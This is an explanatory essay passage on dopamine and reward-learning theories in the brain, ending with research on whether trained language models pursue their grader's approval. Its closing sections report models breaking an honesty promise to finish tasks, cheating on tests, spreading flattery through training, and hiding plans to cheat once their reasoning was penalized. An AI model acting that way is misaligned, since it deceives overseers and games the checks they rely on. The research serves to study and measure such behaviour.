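Dabney and colleagues looked for this disagreement in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had already made. In one experiment, mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. Of 40 dopamine neurons, 13 fired significantly more than usual when the mouse got 5 microliters, and 10 fired significantly less. The amount at which a neuron switched between these responses was fairly consistent between random halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.58.

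In another experiment, different smells signaled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water to mice. Ten of 31 neurons were optimistic, responding to the 50 percent smell more as they did to the 90 percent smell. Nine were pessimistic, responding to it more as they did to the 10 percent smell. The researchers expected about three such neurons by chance. In the experiment with different reward amounts, neurons that switched at larger rewards also responded more steeply to gains than to losses, as the theory requires.

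That last result is the most convincing, because adding noise to the old theory doesn't reproduce it. Most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, so changes in a mouse's mood or thirst might have created some of the differences between them. But in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of the 16 responded positively to 5 microliters, while 5 responded negatively. Dabney and colleagues found that differences in how eagerly the mice licked did not explain which neurons were optimistic.

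*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar range of predictions in single neurons of the monkey cortex. Harvard researchers later found that neurons in the mouse striatum also carry information about how much a reward varies. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine supply, this information became disorganized, but the neurons still represented the average reward. This is better evidence that dopamine helps the brain learn the range of possible rewards, but it doesn't show that mice use the information when they choose.

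### One learning system that trains another

Changing a value a little after each outcome can be slow, but animals sometimes solve a new problem almost at once. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, with food always under the same one. After six tries he replaced both objects. The monkeys learned slowly at first, but after many such problems they needed only one try to learn which object hid the food. If they found food, they stayed with that object, and if not, they switched.

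In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) suggested that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until the cortex can learn by itself through changes in its activity. To test whether this could work, they simulated the cortex as a neural network with looping connections.

1. At each step the network receives what it sees, its last action and the last reward.
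2. Over thousands of related problems, reward prediction errors gradually change its weights. In one set of problems, the network chooses between two levers that pay out at different rates.
3. The researchers then fix all the weights and give it a new pair of levers.
4. The network tries both levers and settles on the better one. Its synapses can't change, so its activity must be keeping track of what each lever has paid.

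Like people, the network also adjusted faster when the payoffs changed often. On a version of Harlow's problem, it learned to choose correctly after a single try. But only 14 of the 50 networks reached the best performance, and the published learning curve averages only those 14. Slow training by reward can therefore produce a fast learner, but it doesn't do so reliably in this model.

The theory also helps explain a puzzling finding about dopamine. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to signals that had never come before a reward. The rats had learned that these signals led to other signals, and only later that the other signals led to food. Simple temporal-difference learning gives the earlier signals no value, because nothing valuable followed them at the time.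 If the prefrontal cortex supplies the prediction used to calculate the error, what it has inferred about the task will affect dopamine too.

Later experiments support parts of the theory. In 2023 Ryoma Hattori and colleagues blocked lasting synaptic change in part of the prefrontal cortex in mice. This kept the mice from becoming better learners over many sessions, but mice that were already trained could still adapt within a session. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) describes rats that learned to search for food at places that emptied and refilled. As the rats learned the rule, activity in their prefrontal cortex changed systematically. Neither experiment shows that dopamine trained the cortex. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggested testing this more directly by disrupting dopamine bursts early in training and seeing whether the faster kind of learning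 still appears.

### Signals that don't look like reward errors

Dopamine neurons also respond to some surprises that are neither better nor worse than expected. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed either the number of drops that rats expected or only their flavor. The neurons fired more in both cases. If a rat likes both flavors equally, a change of flavor should produce no reward error, so the neurons seem to signal some errors in predicting what will happen, as well as errors in predicting how good it will be.

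Dopamine signals also differ between regions. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues in London reported that dopamine at the back of the mouse striatum signals an error about actions. This signal rises when a mouse does something it doesn't usually do in that situation, regardless of the reward. It could turn a frequent response into a habit, which would explain why the woman still turns towards the bakery when she isn't hungry.

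Some regional differences in dopamine activity may come from the same learning rule with a different setting. In parts of the striatum, dopamine keeps rising as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which seems to contradict the theory. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* suggests that learned values fade faster in some regions than in others. In the juice example, if the tone loses a fifth of its value between trials, its value levels off at about 0.67 at the start of each trial, and the juice keeps producing an error of about 0.33. A persistent response to an expected reward can therefore still be a reward error.

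Other researchers think dopamine mainly affects motivation. *Putting desire on a budget* explains this view, in which dopamine determines how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. In 2019 Ali Mohebi and colleagues found that dopamine release in part of the rat striatum rose when rewards had been frequent and the rats were eager to work, even though midbrain dopamine neurons did not fire more. Dopamine could easily have both roles, with bursts for learning and slower changes for motivation.

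*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* points out that two types of striatal neuron often fire together, even though they have opposite effects on movement and dopamine changes their synapses differently. A complete theory would have to explain how the right synapses still get credit for an action.

### Does the brain learn backwards from rewards?

The most serious rival theory, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), came from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco in 2022. A temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow a signal. In ANCCR, the animal instead waits until something important happens and then works out what came before it. According to the theory, dopamine marks the events worth explaining in this way.

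The brain can turn the backward question into a forward prediction:

chance of reward after the tone = share of rewards that followed the tone × (number of rewards ÷ number of tones)

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones and gets 10 drinks in an hour, and 8 of the drinks, a share of 0.8, follow a tone. Multiplying 0.8 by the 10 drinks and dividing by the 20 tones gives 0.4, which matches the share of tones that led to a drink (8 of 20).

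Both parts of the calculation have to cover the same stretch of the past. If rewards are ten times rarer, the mouse has a tenth as many chances to update the share, so each reward should change it about ten times as much. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Mice heard a short tone and then got sugar water, with about one minute between trials for some mice and ten minutes for others.

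Mice that received rewards one minute apart needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice that received them ten minutes apart needed fewer than nine. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half to learn, and nine-tenths of the first group's practice had apparently made no difference. Dopamine responses to the tone showed the same ratio, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The pattern did not hold when rewards were an hour apart, because those mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

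The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that got only six rewards a day, but a minute apart, still learned slowly, so the fast learners did not learn faster just because they were less full or less tired. In another group, the tone led to sugar only half the time. This doubled the time between rewards, and the mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half the usual number.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed learning rate, but weaker evidence against prediction errors. ANCCR scored 347 and ordinary temporal-difference learning scored 446 on a statistical measure of fit to the mice's behavior, where lower is better. When Burke and colleagues let the learning rate in the temporal-difference model grow with the time between rewards, its score fell to 353. They object that nothing in the theory requires this adjustment, and the adjusted model still failed to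 match how large the dopamine responses became. But temporal-difference theorists had always left the learning rate open, so they can accept a new rule for it without giving up prediction errors.

The timing of the dips is a bigger problem for them. Once a mouse has learned to expect sugar, its dopamine should dip when the sugar is missing, signaling a negative error. In six mice that got sugar half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after an average of 25 missed rewards, but did not dip at a missing reward until after 107. Dips are harder to detect than bursts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because the response to the tone had almost reached full size before the dips reached half of theirs.

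Other results favor the forward-looking theory. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues in Uchida's laboratory found that as mice learned that a smell meant water, their dopamine response shifted gradually earlier, from the water towards the smell. Many versions of temporal-difference learning predict this shift, because the value of a reward spreads back step by step to the moments before it.

Lechen Qian and colleagues, also at Harvard, tested the theories directly against each other. They taught mice that a smell meant water, then gave some mice extra water without warning and others extra water after a different smell. In both cases a smaller share of the water followed the original smell, so a simple backward calculation predicts that both groups will lose interest in it. In a forward calculation, water without warning makes waiting itself more valuable, so the original smell adds less.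 Water after another smell doesn't have this effect. The mice that got water without warning lost more interest in the original smell, as the forward calculation predicts.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a 2026 paper on ANCCR, replies that the mice may have learned to treat the two smells as the same because both led to the same water. If so, the second group still got all its water after "a smell". This is possible, and researchers could test it by stopping the water after one smell and seeing whether mice also lose interest in the other.

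As of December 2026, I think the reward error is still the better account of the brief bursts, because it explains results from many laboratories, including Steinberg's causal experiment. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, from October 2026, also treats the newer findings as complications rather than a refutation. But the simple version, with one error for the whole brain and a fixed learning rate, is probably wrong.

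### Who paid

| Finding | Main source of support | Part played by a large program |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey recordings and the error theory, 1990s | Ordinary research funding | None; the programs had not begun |
| Errors from inferred value (Sadacca and colleagues) and from changed flavor (Takahashi and colleagues) | NIH's own laboratories | None known |
| Prefrontal cortex as a learning system (Wang and Kurth-Nelson) | DeepMind | None known |
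| Optimistic and pessimistic neurons (Dabney and colleagues) | DeepMind, with recordings from Harvard | None known |
| Harvard's later tests of that finding | NIH, including a grant of $1,784,522 | BRAIN Initiative possibly paid |
| Gradual shift of dopamine towards the smell (Amo and colleagues) | NIH and others | BRAIN Initiative probably paid in part |
| Errors about actions (Greenstreet and colleagues) | Gatsby Foundation and Wellcome Trust | None known |
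| Time between rewards (Burke and colleagues) | Mainly NIH | BRAIN Initiative helped with a tool |

The tool in the last row is dLight, a protein that glows when dopamine is present. Lin Tian's laboratory in California published it in 2018 with support from the BRAIN Initiative. Burke and colleagues needed a sensor of this kind to follow dopamine release moment by moment as the mice learned. The initiative's spending on tools therefore helped researchers challenge a theory almost 30 years old.

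The initiative also funded a large Harvard-led team to study dopamine in the striatum. Uchida's laboratory was part of that team, so the initiative probably paid for some of the work by Amo and colleagues. It is less clear whether the initiative funded the grant to test distributional learning. NIH's grant record, *Distributional reinforcement learning in the brain* (2020), lists the whole $1.8 million in one year for a project of about three years. Bader and colleagues describe similar advance payments for many BRAIN awards, but the record doesn't mention the initiative.

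DeepMind's role as a funder is partly an inference. The acknowledgments in its two papers name no funder, but most of the scientists worked there. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and Matthew Botvinick, also listed the Gatsby Unit as an affiliation on the 2018 paper. The 2020 study could not have been done without recordings that Harvard had already made with its own funding.

Funding statements are also weak evidence because they rarely show how much of the work each grant paid for, or whether the work would have happened without it. Scientists who use a tool cite its inventors but not its funders, so the table probably understates how much the programs helped with methods. The table also covers only a few prominent findings out of hundreds of studies on dopamine, and the BRAIN Initiative has certainly supported others.

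A few theorists and a laboratory studying monkeys developed the central theory before any of the programs started. The BRAIN Initiative later made it easier to test. The Human Brain Project dropped its theme on motivation and reward and has no known part in any of these findings.

### Why is the juice worth 1?

The theory explains how a tone gains value once juice is rewarding, but not why juice is rewarding. In the equation, reward is a number that comes from outside. If we change the juice's reward from 1 to −1, the monkey will learn to dread the tone by the same rule. The rule also works if the reward is progress at a task, as it was for the curious robots.

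None of the newer theories explains where a reward's value comes from. An optimistic neuron predicts more water than a pessimistic one, but neither determines how good water is. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network developed its own way of learning, but the researchers decided which choices to reward. Burke and colleagues had to set the "innate meaningfulness" of the sugar water to 1 and that of the tone to 0 before their simulated mice could learn.

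The real mice did not start from zero either, because Burke and colleagues had restricted their water until they weighed about 85 to 90 percent of their original weight, so that a few microliters of sugar water would be worth working for. A mouse that has just drunk its fill cares much less about the same drop. To explain that difference, researchers have to find out how the state of the body changes the reward itself.

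## From the brain's reward circuits to the goals of AI systems

Rats normally hate very salty water. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge at the University of Michigan used this dislike to find out how quickly the state of the body can change what an animal wants. Whenever a certain lever slid into the cage, a tube squirted strong brine into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then injected them with drugs that make a rat's body react as if it had run short of salt, which had never happened to these rats. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted brine in their new state.

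Simple temporal-difference learning can't explain this, because the lever still had the negative value the rats had learned in training, and no new outcome had corrected it. The rats apparently remembered that the lever signaled salt, and another process in their brains now treated salt as good.

Researchers know some of the cells involved in hunger. AgRP neurons, named after a chemical they release, lie in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. In 2011 Scott Sternson's laboratory at Janelia used light to activate several hundred of them in well-fed mice, which began to eat within minutes. Four years later, the laboratory found that mice avoided flavors and places they had experienced while these neurons were active. Hunger therefore seems to be unpleasant in itself, and food may be rewarding partly because it reduces these neurons' activity. None of the large programs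 is known to have contributed to the salt or hunger experiments.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, a private California foundation, has built a general theory on findings like these. In a 2022 series of essays, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up about 96 percent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it contains almost no knowledge at first, although genes determine its layout and learning rules. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits develop according to a genetic plan and supply innate drives and rewards.

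In the salt experiment, the learning subsystem would have predicted salt when the lever appeared, and the steering subsystem would have compared that prediction with what the body needed.

Concerns more abstract than salt pose a harder problem. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but not one that responds to an unfair rent. People learn what rent is, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one person to the next, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons to connect to a reward.

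Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors in the learning subsystem, which he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to anticipate a particular signal from the steering subsystem, by a rule of this kind:

change in weight = η × (signal from the steering subsystem − prediction) × activity of the input

When a child touches a hot stove, the steering subsystem sends a pain signal of 1. The neurons that represent the stove were active and the prediction was 0, so their weights rise. After a few repetitions, the thought of touching the stove alone produces the prediction, and the child keeps away. The steering subsystem still has no concept of a stove, but it now receives a warning whenever the child thinks of touching one.

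### How a crude signal might lead to caring about people

In a 2024 essay, Byrnes sketched how the same mechanism could produce concern for others. Applied to the woman who cares about her town's small shops, it would work roughly like this:

1. When she was born, her brainstem contained a crude detector for faces and voices. Newborns do turn to follow a face-like pattern more than a scrambled one.
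2. Each time the detector fired, it trained a predictor in her learning subsystem to recognize that a person was present. The predictor had access to everything her cortex represented, so it became much better than the detector.
3. As an adult, she thinks about the baker, who is at home worrying about the rent. The predictor fires although no face is in view.
4. Imagining the baker's worry activates some of the neurons that are active when she worries herself. Her predictor for distress therefore fires weakly too.
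5. An innate rule in the steering subsystem turns the combination of "person" and "distress" into a mildly negative reward, and relief into a positive one.
6. Ordinary learning from reward then makes her more likely to think of ways to help the baker, and to act on them.

This would explain why she keeps writing to the council after she stops eating wheat, since the reward never depended on the bread. But most of the theory is conjecture. The only link in this chain with direct experimental support is newborns' interest in faces. Nobody has found the human circuit that combines "person" with "distress". The theory must also include a way to distinguish friends from enemies, because people sometimes enjoy a rival's distress. The rule would produce that reaction if the sign of the reward changed.

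Mice provide the closest evidence for an innate rule about others. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied neurons in the hypothalamus that produce a chemical called galanin. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males groomed the pups. In 2018 the laboratory activated only the fibers that run from these neurons to the region with dopamine neurons, and the mice climbed a barrier more often to reach the pups. A genetically specified circuit can evidently make an animal work to be near its young. Concern about something as abstract as someone's rent would also require the learned predictors in Byrnes's theory.

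Some evidence also goes against such a neat division. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, but Cory Root and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice need part of it for innate reactions to certain smells, such as avoiding fox odor. Byrnes could reassign that part, but if he had to move enough parts, the division would no longer predict much.

### Thousands of cell types

Supporters of the theory also point to the cell atlases. To make one, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of brain cells, then use a computer to group cells with similar patterns. In December 2023, Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 groups. The lower parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, had many more types of neuron than the upper parts, including the cortex. Jonah Langlieb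 and colleagues, mostly at the Broad Institute, found the same pattern in an independent atlas. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues also found unusually diverse neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain of three human donors, regions that are mostly part of the brainstem.

Byrnes's theory would lead us to expect this. An innate circuit works only if particular neurons connect to particular partners, so different genes must mark its neurons. A learning circuit can repeat a few types of neuron many times and let experience set the strength of their connections.

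The BRAIN Initiative supported all three atlases, mainly through a cell census network that began in 2017 with plans to spend about $250 million over five years. Small studies had already found many cell types in parts of the hypothalamus, but the initiative has a strong claim to credit because comparing cells across the whole brain required laboratories to use compatible methods on millions of them. The atlases may be the most relevant result from any of the large programs for understanding where rewards come from, although the network's aim was to list the brain's cell types.

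Several other explanations fit the atlases, however:

- The hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, temperature, sleep, swallowing and the release of hormones. These jobs need specialized cells whether or not the cells have anything to do with reward.
- Neurons keep some of the gene activity of the place where they formed in the embryo. Siletti and colleagues found that their groups largely followed these origins, so some of the variety may reflect a cell's history more than its function.
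- The number of types depends on how finely the computer divides them. Yao and colleagues found that the types in the lower brain were more numerous but also more alike.

Suppose Byrnes's theory makes the observed pattern 90 percent likely and bodily control alone makes it 70 percent likely. Observing the pattern then multiplies the theory's odds by only about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7). Researchers would learn much more by activating one type of cell at a time and seeing whether the animal seeks or avoids the experience, as Sternson's group did with hunger. The atlases make this easier because they list the genes that distinguish each type.

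### Can anyone work out the brain's reward function?

Such experiments could eventually help describe the brain's whole reward function, the rule that determines how rewarding each situation is. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring this function, along with the brain's loss functions, which measure the errors that learning reduces. They hoped AI developers could use the results to better specify what a system should do. They suggested combining three techniques.

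The first approach is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which one develops activity most like the brain's. If a network trained to predict the next moment of a film matches the visual cortex better than a network trained to name objects does, the cortex may also be learning to predict. But networks trained on different tasks often develop similar features, so a good match doesn't show which task the brain is learning.

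*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behavior to reward. Suppose a monkey chooses a grape over a piece of cucumber 88 times in 100. A common model of choice gives:

reward of grape − reward of cucumber = ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ÷ β ≈ 2 ÷ β

Here β measures how consistently the monkey picks what it likes more. If β is 1, the difference in reward is 2, and if β is 4, it is 0.5. The choices fit both answers equally well, so the monkey may like grapes much more and choose carelessly, or like them slightly more and choose carefully. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general version of this problem in 2018, and showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it. Brain recordings could help, because the response of dopamine neurons to an unexpected grape gives a separate measure of how rewarding the grape is.

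The remaining technique compares related species. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles usually don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues gave male meadow voles extra receptors for the hormone vasopressin in part of the forebrain, and the voles began to prefer a familiar partner. Such comparisons can show which biological change alters a drive, but only if the drive differs between species that researchers can study.

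Mineault and colleagues described many of the proposals they surveyed as embryonic, and thought detailed simulations of whole brains were probably many years away. Inferring human rewards is also difficult because researchers can't activate single types of cell in the hypothalamus of healthy people. They can do so in mice, but the drives that AI developers would most like to understand, such as fairness, may be weakest or absent in mice.

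Mineault and colleagues raise the objection that people are poor models of safety, since they fight wars, favor their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They argue that even copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi wouldn't solve this, because the copy could behave differently in other circumstances, much as identical twins can lead different lives. They propose copying only selected properties, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate and understand other minds.

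That is a reasonable answer for perception, which engineers can test separately. It is less convincing for motives, because good and bad ones may depend on the same circuits. A mouse with a new litter cares for her pups and also attacks strangers. Understanding other minds helps people both comfort and deceive each other.

### Simulated animals and robots with needs

Six years earlier, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) had suggested two approaches to the problem. Some researchers would simulate simple animals in detail, including their bodies and surroundings, starting with the roundworm and moving on to the fruit fly and the zebrafish. Others would study how human values depend on the brain. Sarma and colleagues expected the two lines of research to connect because even insects share some chemical systems for motivation with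 mammals.

They tentatively divided human values into drives that all mammals share, human elaborations of those drives, and the products of thousands of years of culture and deliberation. They took the list of shared drives from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who named seven, including play, fear and care. Human elaborations include family membership and gift giving. An AI system that began with this outline might need fewer examples to learn what people care about, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

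The division is useful because it separates what biology might explain from what it probably can't. The woman's sympathy for the baker may come from a mammalian drive, but her belief that a town should protect its small shops also depends on politics and history. However, Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists dispute Panksepp's list because they doubt that each emotion has its own circuit.

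Sarma and colleagues also proposed giving simulated animals the safety tests that researchers use for artificial agents. In some of these tests, an agent can get reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing its task. Addiction is a similar failure in animals, and Sarma and colleagues asked whether some species are more prone to it than others. The experiment would be interesting, but the simulated animals would first need drives that could go wrong, and even the fly model that responds to sugar has no hunger.

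Zador and colleagues want machines to have needs of their own. They argue that toddlers learn from internal goals, such as seeking food and comfort and avoiding hot stoves, and that robots may need similar goal states to learn in complicated places without enormous amounts of training data. Their roadmap's goals for the next five years include sensors for force, pressure and temperature, and reflexes such as withdrawing from pain. Its goals for 10 to 20 years from now include robots that act on their own in ordinary homes and can learn the ethical side of their actions.

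A pain reflex would be useful and fairly easy to test. Lasting internal goals are riskier, because a robot that needs to protect its battery has a reason to ignore someone who asks it to keep working. Zador and colleagues argue for such goals mainly because they would help robots learn. Whether they would also make robots safer depends on which goals the designers choose, and neuroscientists don't yet have a list of goals that designers could copy.

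Little of the money that followed has gone to studying rewards. The Amaranth Foundation, where Mineault works, reportedly gave about $30 million to Enigma, a Stanford project led by Andreas Tolias, but Enigma mainly builds digital twins of the visual system. Astera pays for Byrnes's theoretical work. Nobody appears to have funded the full plan Sarma and colleagues proposed.

One idea about empathy was tested on language models. Brain scans suggest that unusually altruistic people respond to someone else's pain somewhat as they do to their own. In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the software company AE Studio tried to create a similar overlap in language models. They trained the models to have nearly the same internal activity for a sentence about themselves as for a matching sentence about somebody else. They then asked which room the models would recommend to a would-be burglar when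 one room held something valuable. One small model named the room without the valuable item 73.6 percent of the time before this training and 17.2 percent afterwards. For two larger models, the rate fell from 100 percent to below 10 percent.

The training clearly changed the models' answers in this situation, but that doesn't show that they came to care about anyone, and honesty towards a burglar is an odd sign of concern for others. The method was inspired by neuroscience but used no brain data.

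### Testing whether a model pursues its grader's approval

Meanwhile, machine learning researchers began to examine AI systems directly to learn how goals form in them. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on many tasks, such as writing programs, and an automatic *grader* scores the results. A model trained this way might come to pursue what its users want or what it predicts the grader will reward, and its behavior is the same either way as long as the two coincide.

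Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, and at OpenAI. They defined *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they gave copies of the same model opposite false beliefs:

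1. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one harmless programming style, such as double quotation marks, and a similar description in which users prefer single ones.
2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 memos, articles and other documents, and the researchers trained a copy of the model on them.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
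4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If the copies follow the grader in both worlds, the model is a reward-seeker on these tasks. The grader's preference must conflict with the users' preference, because in early tests with only one preference, models assumed that everyone else probably agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style it believed European law required, because it concluded that the leadership would support the law.

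The researchers used documents because stating the grader's preference in the task can give misleading results. Some models treated such statements as a test and chose whatever seemed likely to make them look good. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target for each.

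They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions on average sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed little. In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The last column below compares the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs.

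| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing. It seems to have already assumed that the grader does, and it became honest when the documents said otherwise. In another experiment, a different model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader much more after training that rewarded cheating on tests, with the average shift in its behavior rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

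This is strong evidence that the late version of o3 was sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The evidence that reinforcement learning generally causes this is weaker, because the main result comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post from December 2026 (vigji, 2026), tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but anyone claiming that reinforcement learning generally causes the effect would have to explain why the two models differed.

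Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which Anthropic researchers found that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal patterns for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When the researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. As in Steinberg's experiment on dopamine in rats, the researchers changed the suspected cause instead of only observing it.

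The method can't show why a model pursues the grader's approval. An employee may please her manager because she enjoys praise or because she wants a promotion, and she will behave the same way in either case until the manager leaves. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, although the two kinds of model could act very differently once nobody is grading them.

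### Why a habit spreads during training

A habit can become more common in training even if the grader never rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population, also describes this process. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it comes down to:

change in share = share × (1 − share) × (growth of answers with the trait − growth of answers without it)

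Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers flatter the user. The grader checks only whether an answer is correct, but the flattering answers happen to be correct more often. A round of training therefore multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by about 0.87, which raises the share of flattering answers to 48 percent. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and their estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models during training.

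Reward-seeking can spread in the same way. An earlier online essay, *Physics of RL*, used a simple mathematical model to predict when it will. In the model, a system can solve each kind of task by a method specific to that task, or by reasoning about what earns reward. If 10,000 training attempts are divided evenly among 10 kinds of task, each specific method gets up to 1,000 attempts to improve, but with 1,000 kinds it gets at most 10. Reasoning about reward can improve with every attempt in both cases, if what the system learns on one task carries over to others. More varied training should therefore favor reward-seeking.

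The prediction depends on strong assumptions. Reasoning about reward must give better results on average at the start, and it must carry over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The model also assumes that improving one method doesn't help the other, which *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. A commenter raised the more basic objection that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, so varied training should favor every general skill, including the ones developers want.

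On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), which introduces a formal framework for such questions. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is a way to measure the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several ways of training language models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. Developers could use such measurements to find which part of the training causes a bad habit and change that part, instead of punishing the habit afterwards.

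No brain program is known to have contributed to any of these studies. Højmark and colleagues used methods developed for language models, and Soubki and colleagues borrowed from evolutionary biology. Their work has a practical advantage over most neuroscience because researchers can save a model at any point in training, copy it and give the copies different beliefs, which they can't do with a mouse.

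### How far the comparison with the brain goes

In both brains and AI systems, reward can shape behavior without becoming the goal. A woman can want her bakery to survive without knowing that she has dopamine neurons. Animals can also come to pursue the reward signal more directly. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a weak current into certain parts of their brains, and some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. A reward-seeking model is somewhat like those rats, but unlike them, it reasons about its grader.

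An AI system can also go wrong without pursuing the reward signal itself. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined someone rewarding an AI system according to their own heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The system might take control of its reward signal, leave the signal alone but force the person to exercise forever, or suggest a sensible walk. The second outcome would be just as bad for the person as the first, so anyone who copied the brain's rewards into a machine would have to prevent both.

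The timing of reward is different too. An animal's drives keep correcting it throughout its life, so the street corner by the bakery loses its appeal after a few disappointing mornings. A language model usually receives no reward once its developers finish training it, and its weights stay fixed while people use it. It also begins reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains ideas about honesty, promises and examinations. Reward can strengthen some of these ideas and weaken others. A newborn has not learned from any such writing, and in Byrnes's theory the steering subsystem has to guide its learning from the beginning.

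The most important difference may be what the reward depends on. If Byrnes is right, a person's steering subsystem responds to thoughts as well as actions, so the woman can feel bad about merely planning to cheat the baker. Graders mostly score what a model produces. Developers could also score the model's reasoning, but this can backfire. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning the plans.
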